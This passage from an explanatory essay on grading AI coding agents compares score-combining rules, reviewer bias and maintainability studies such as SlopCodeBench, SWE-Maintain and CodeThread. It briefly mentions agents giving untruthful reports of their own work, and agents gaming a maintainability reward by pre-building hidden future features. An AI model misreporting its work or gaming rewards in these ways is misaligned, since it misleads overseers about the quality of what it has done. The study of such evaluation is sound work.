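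### Combining the checks into one grade

When a project has several checks, someone has to decide how to combine the scores. An average lets a high score on one check make up for a low score on another. The HubSpot clone scored about 85% on its programmed tests and 14% in the browser, so it would average almost 50%.

Counting only the lowest score, as SWE-Marathon does for four of its product clones, prevents this. If every check gives only 0 or 1, this is the same as requiring all of them to pass. FrontierCode's maintainers instead mark some criteria as blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria the change meets.

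The choice of rule can decide which project wins. Here are three mug shops with scores on three checks. In the last column, the tests and the security check are blockers that need a full score, and all three checks have equal weight:

| Shop | Tests | Security | Design | Average | Lowest score | Blockers, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well but is easy to attack | 100% | 50% | 100% | **83%** | 50% | 0% |
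| Works safely but has untidy code | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 40% | **80%** |
| Mediocre at everything | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | **75%** | 0% |

Choosing by average score selects a shop that attackers can get into. Choosing by lowest score avoids that but selects one that fails a quarter of its tests, because this rule treats untidy code as seriously as a failed payment. Blockers give the most sensible result here, if someone has chosen them well. The lowest-score rule doesn't require anyone to choose blockers, so it suits projects where every check is essential, such as a clone whose server and pages must both work.

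*sudo L7* (2026) grades 60 open-ended engineering tasks with 1,287 criteria, of which 374 are blockers. Of these blockers, 54% are unrelated to whether the software works. In 48 of the 60 tasks, an agent can fail for giving an untruthful report of its own work.

Every required check adds its own false fails, as every test does in a long suite. METR's maintainers accepted 68% of good human changes. If a grade required approval from two such maintainers, and their mistakes were independent, only 46% of those changes would pass (0.68² ≈ 0.46). Required checks therefore have to be reliable, which is a good reason to let tests and attacks block a change before matters of style do.

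### When reviewers disagree

The 68% figure also supports an objection to using reviewers as a standard. If maintainers reject almost a third of the work their own projects accepted, some of their complaints about AI-written code must be matters of taste.

Prejudice may also affect reviewers' decisions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept human-written and AI-written changes that had passed the same automatic checks. For changes that reorganize code, 146 reviewers rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed some changes only because they looked AI-generated, and closed most without comment. A trainer who used such decisions as a reward would teach a model to hide its style as well as to write better code.

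However, neither taste nor prejudice explains most of METR's result. The reviewers did not know who had written each change, although they may have recognized some of the human-written ones. The correction also accounts for how strict they were with everyone's changes.

METR then repeated the analysis with a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, so it leaves much less room for disagreement over final details. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

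Reviewing the criteria before grading can also remove some of the personal preference in them. In *SWE Atlas*, three engineers review every criterion, and the benchmark drops any that at least two consider invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Lu and colleagues have each maintainer test the criteria on a valid solution that differs from the reference.

Some preferences are legitimate even if other engineers do not share them. For example, the people who will maintain the mug shop may want all its prices in cents, and a supplier can easily comply if told in advance.

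The split warning is harder to judge. One maintainer considers it serious enough to reject the change, but another could reasonably accept the change because the program prints exactly the right text. Rereading the code will not settle the disagreement, because the objection is a prediction that the next person to change `LOG_WARNING` will run into trouble.

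## Grading maintainability by what happens to later changes

Software is maintainable if it is easy to understand, fix and extend. No single test can establish this, but a grader can request many further changes, test each result and count how many succeed.

Here are two ways to write the mug shop's ten percent discount, which appears on the basket page and again when the customer pays:

```python
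# Shop A
def basket_total(total):      return total * 90 // 100
def amount_to_charge(total):  return total * 90 // 100

# Shop B
def discounted(total):        return total * 90 // 100
def basket_total(total):      return discounted(total)
def amount_to_charge(total):  return discounted(total)
```

Both shops behave identically, so they get the same result on every behavioural test. The owner then raises the discount to 15%. In Shop B, this means changing one line. In Shop A, if a programmer changes only the first line, the shop will promise one price and charge another, and a test that compares the two amounts will fail.

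### How to run the comparison

A failed change doesn't prove that the code was bad, because the request may have been difficult or the programmer careless. A fair comparison has to hold those things constant:

1. Take two versions of the same software, one by the agent under test and one by human programmers.
2. Prepare a chain of change requests, with hidden tests for each.
3. Give every request to the same maintainer (the same model with the same instructions and time limit), once for each version. Start a new session each time, so that only the code carries over.
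4. After each change, run the new tests and all the earlier ones that still apply. A test that expects a ten percent discount has to go once the discount is 15%.
5. Compare how often the changes succeed on the two versions.

Suppose a maintainer attempts 40 changes to each version of a shop:

| | Succeeds on the agent's version | Fails on the agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the human version | 18 | 8 |
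| Fails on the human version | 4 | 10 |

The maintainer succeeds on 26 of 40 changes to the human version (65%) and 22 of 40 to the agent's (55%), but this difference could easily be chance. Only 12 changes had different results on the two versions, and they split 8 to 4 in favor of the human version. Twelve tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. With 400 changes and the same proportions, the split would be 80 to 40, which would almost never happen by chance. Detecting even a fairly large difference this way takes hundreds of changes.

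### Agents that extend their own programs

A simpler design leaves out the human version and has an agent build on its own work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each with three to eight checkpoints at which the agent has to extend its program. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code. The program handles only Python at first, and later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through its first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

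The instructions describe only what a user can observe, so the agent chooses the design and has to live with it. It never sees the tests. Across 15 models and 196 checkpoints, no model completed a single problem without failing a test somewhere. The best was GPT-5.5:

| Tests that had to pass | Checkpoints passed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Tests of features stated or shown in the instructions | 66.8% |
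| All tests of the new checkpoint | 28.1% |
| All tests of the new checkpoint and all earlier ones | 14.8% |

When GPT-5.5 got everything in a new checkpoint right, its program still failed an earlier test almost half the time. Newer models have barely improved on this. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the project, reports on its benchmark results page, *Software Engineering*, that GPT-6 Astra passes 16.3% of checkpoints by the strictest standard, three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5.

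*Multi-step SWE*, by Zeng, Liu and Lin, uses the same design with much larger steps. Each of its 574 steps has a budget of two to four hours and an all-or-nothing reward. Most steps also retest earlier behaviour. In steps that involve speeding up an existing library, the new code must also run faster than the reference solution.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps. The median task has eight steps, so if successes were independent, it would complete about 1% of tasks (0.568⁸ ≈ 0.01). It actually completed 18.5%, because successes and failures cluster. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

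Much of that gap may have causes other than building on bad code. Some tasks are hard throughout, and weak models fail more often at every step. Zeng, Liu and Lin have no runs in which an agent starts a later step from the reference solution, and list this as future work. Without such runs, neither *Multi-step SWE* nor SlopCodeBench can show how many of the later failures the earlier code caused.

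Chains of changes show weaknesses that isolated tasks miss. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents over 227 rounds of changing requirements and found that single-round scores can overstate an agent's reliability and rank agents differently.

### Measuring the code without changing it

Requesting changes is slow, so programmers have long tried to estimate maintainability from the code alone. Orlanski and colleagues calculate two such static measures at every checkpoint. One is verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Shop A's repeated formula is a small example of such duplication.

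The other is structural erosion, which measures how far a program's complexity gathers in a few functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a function, which is roughly the number of decisions plus one. Each function then gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. Suppose a shop's code has a 100-line checkout function with a complexity of 17, and two 25-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The checkout function has a mass of 17 × √100 = 170, and the small functions have a mass of 3 × √25 = 15 each. Erosion is 170/200, or 85%. If a programmer splits the checkout function into four 25-line functions with a complexity of 5 each, erosion falls to zero, although the code does what it did before.

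Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. These differences are large, but the human projects served different purposes and had often been tidied up over many years. The finding that agents' code erodes five times as fast is even weaker, because it compares a checkpoint that always adds a feature with the interval between two randomly chosen changes in a project's history.

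Erosion hardly predicted whether the next change would work. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, where zero means no relationship. The number of lines was a better predictor, at −0.212. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid messy code cut erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints passed under the strictest standard fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Code that looked much cleaner was no easier for the agent to extend correctly, at least over a handful of checkpoints. A real effect could still exist but be hard to detect, because most of the programs were badly eroded and most of the checkpoints failed.

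Static measures may be better at predicting effort. Erosion correlated at 0.167 with the cost of the next checkpoint, though the number of lines again had a stronger correlation, at 0.502. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 agent-written pull requests, links review costs to CodeHealth, a commercial score that falls with each known warning sign in a file. Its main analysis adjusts for the number of changed lines but not for the size of the files the agents had to read, so file size may explain some of the link.

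A grader can still use these measures to find functions that deserve a closer look. They are a poor basis for a score, because an agent can improve them by splitting functions mechanically.

### The same change from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, added the missing comparison by having agents make later changes both on top of developers' earlier work and on top of their own. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 chains of three real changes from 50 Python projects, and an agent attempts the second and third changes in each chain both ways. Five agent programs, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

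The researchers first replayed the developers' changes in order and required every earlier test to keep passing, except for a few that a later change had made obsolete. If an earlier test fails during the experiment, the failure therefore points to the agent's code rather than a conflict in the project's history.

Agents completed the new change less often when they built on their own work, by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and this was true for all ten combinations of agent program and model. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, agents in the own-work runs did 1.8 points better, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the result.

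Pan and colleagues then separated the later changes according to whether the agent's code already failed any earlier tests:

| Agent's code before the change | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
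| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Two thirds of the later changes began from code that already failed an earlier test. Agents almost never repaired these faults, which is unsurprising because the tests were hidden and nobody had asked for repairs. The 14-point drop in the first row therefore comes largely from counting old mistakes again at the next step. Those mistakes are a real problem for a project's owner, but the drop measures correctness more than ease of maintenance.

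The last column is better evidence of harm to later work because it excludes the old tests. In one chain, an agent had to add a function that reads a list of file changes from text. Its code dropped the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. The next request was to let another part of the program accept text. The agent did this correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty method and failed again.

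Reporting the failures to the agent would presumably help, though perhaps only a little. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models feedback on which stated requirements their programs had failed. Only 15.4% of the failed stages recovered within two rounds of correction.

When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests (the third row of the table), it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. With changes excluded if the agent had already made them by accident or the researchers could not check them, the agent's code was 2.7 points ahead on the strict standard (interval −0.5 to 6.1). On the new change alone it was 1.1 points behind (interval −3.8 to 1.6), so it may still be slightly worse to build on.

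Pan and colleagues conclude that protecting later maintenance requires keeping the tests passing rather than reviewing agents' code for style. The evidence strongly supports keeping the tests passing, but dismissing style review goes too far. Each chain had only three developer changes, with a median length of 17 lines, and a poor design might take much longer to cause trouble.

### Code that passes its tests but still causes failures

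Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did find a cost in code that had passed its tests. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. Delete the contents of the functions that the task's human fix changes, leaving only their names and arguments.
2. Have an agent rewrite them from a description. Keep the result only if it passes all the project's existing tests and still fails the tests for the original issue.
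3. Have the same agent resolve the issue, once in its own version and once in the original human version.

The researchers tried this with four models on tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Building on agent code lowered the success rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. It raised the rate in three and made no difference in one. Pooling the published counts for all tasks gives success rates of about 53% on human code and 48% on agent code. The average loss was 8.2 points for reorganizing code, 6.3 for new features, and 4.1 for bug fixes.

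Patel and colleagues then looked for the cause in the 454 cases where the two starting points led to different results. Four standard measures of the first step's code, including cyclomatic complexity and length, did not predict which version would do better. The clearest sign in the code was a change in how it handled bad input. Here is an example for the mug shop:

```python
price = prices[item]           # human: an unknown item stops the order
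price = prices.get(item, 0)    # agent: an unknown item is free
```

Both versions pass if every test orders a product that exists. Suppose a maintainer is then asked to show "no longer sold" when a customer orders a discontinued mug. The human version already stops with an error that the new code can catch. The agent's version raises no error, so the same change does nothing and the customer gets the mug for free.

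When the agent's version had a difference of this kind, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high as when it did not. In 54 of the 262 cases it examined, a language model traced the failure directly to a difference in behaviour. If all 54 had succeeded, the overall gap would have shrunk from about five points to three, so most of it remains unexplained.

### Can both results be right?

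The disagreement is unlikely to be chance. A loss of five points lies outside both of Pan and colleagues' intervals for code that passes its tests, and in CodeThread the human version won about 292 of the 454 cases with different results. The explanation is more likely to be in the designs:

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent writes first | Existing functions, from a description | One or two real changes to a project |
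| Tests that this work must pass | The project's existing tests | Hidden tests for those changes |
| Where the later change falls | In the functions that the agent rewrote | In a file that an earlier human change also touched, 61% of the time |
| Agent code that already does the later task | Removed from the comparison | Kept in the main results, removed in a further check |

Passing all earlier tests is probably a weaker condition in CodeThread than in SWE-Maintain. CodeThread's agents rewrite whole functions, and those functions can do many things that the project's tests never check. In SWE-Maintain, the changes are small and reviewers confirmed that each hidden test matches a stated requirement, so less behaviour is likely to go untested.

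CodeThread's filter also puts the agents at a disadvantage by removing some of their best work. If an agent rewrites a function so well that the original bug is gone, the rewritten version passes the new tests and the researchers discard it because no later task would be left to attempt. Only 215 of the 441 eligible tasks from SWE-bench Verified remained for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although some of the others will have dropped out because the rewritten code failed existing tests. The human code may have a further advantage because these are well-known projects that the models have probably seen in training.

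Another possible explanation is that CodeThread's later changes always fall in code the agent wrote, whereas 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later changes are unrelated to the earlier ones. Pan and colleagues' analysis gives little support to this explanation. When an agent's earlier work had touched the functions that the next change needed, the agent was more likely to succeed at a change it had failed when starting from the developers' code.

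SWE-Maintain also includes a case that closely resembles CodeThread's failures. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent repaired only the places that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Code that the developers added later relied on the shared definitions, so 8 of the 10 tests for the third change failed in the agent's version.

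The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the harm that the researchers could trace came from what the code did, and the usual measures of complexity did not predict it. Good regression tests should catch much of this harm, but they have to cover more than the examples in the request. For the mug shop, they would need to cover unknown products, empty baskets and missing prices before the next change is requested. Running CodeThread again with such tests added to its first step would show how much of the remaining gap they remove.

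### When people have to make the changes

In all four studies, the later maintainer was an agent, and in SWE-Maintain and CodeThread it was the same agent that had written the code. An agent may find its own habits easy to follow, and it may cope with a 240-line function that a person would struggle with. So a result of "no disadvantage" for agents doesn't show that people would have none.

The nearest measurement with human maintainers is a 151-participant experiment in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). Programmers added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant, and other programmers then extended the resulting code without AI. Those who extended AI-assisted code did not differ significantly in speed or code quality from those who extended code written without AI. However, the experiment took place in late 2024, when a person typically supervised the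 assistant's suggestions one by one, so it provides little evidence about code that an agent writes alone over several days.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people still did about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files. Those files changed less often than human-written ones, which could mean that they were stable, that few people used them, or that programmers found them hard to understand and left them alone.

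Patel and colleagues left human maintainers out because they would have had to recruit too many, and a rough calculation supports this. If people were affected as much as CodeThread's agents, an experiment would need about 530 pairs of changes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1.3 hours per change, the average in METR's study of unmerged work, that is nearly 1,400 hours of programming. The actual total would be higher, because the same person cannot make the same change twice without remembering the first attempt, and programmers differ.

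### What it costs as a training reward

A trainer could reward an agent based on how well later changes to its code go. Scoring each attempt would then require several more attempts by a maintainer. Snorkel AI reports that a SlopCodeBench checkpoint costs $1.33 with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, so five later changes would add about $6.65 per attempt. Each run of the earlier experiment on fractional rewards had 786,432 attempts, which would bring the added cost to about $5.2 million per run. Agents in *Multi-step SWE* spent a median of 45 minutes on each later step. If steps took that long, five changes in a row would delay every reward by almost four hours.

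The reward would also be very noisy. If the maintainer succeeds about half the time, the success rate over five independent changes has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The differences in these studies were around five points, and reducing the standard error to that size would take 100 later changes for each attempt.

The maintainer has to stay the same throughout training, or the reward will rise just because the maintainer is improving. The later requests must also stay hidden from the agent. Otherwise it could build the features in advance, or fill the code with options for those particular changes, without making the code easier to extend in other ways.

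Penalizing broken regression tests takes far less work, because the trainer runs those tests anyway. *WEAVE* (2026) uses a reward that rises with the share of new tests passed and with completed tasks, and falls when tests that used to pass begin to fail. If Pan and colleagues are right, a penalty like this should prevent much of the harm to later changes without anyone having to request those changes.

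A pass-or-fail reward would not distinguish Shop A from Shop B, since both pass every test. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) has a model rank the attempts that pass, using criteria such as unnecessary changes and consistency with the rest of the code. Training with these rankings led to higher pass rates on DeepSWE than training with a pass-or-fail reward. This shows that the agent got better at finishing tasks, but not that its code became easier to build on. To check that, a trainer could take a few hundred pairs of passing solutions, request the same changes to both solutions in each pair, and see whether the one the model ranked higher is easier to change.
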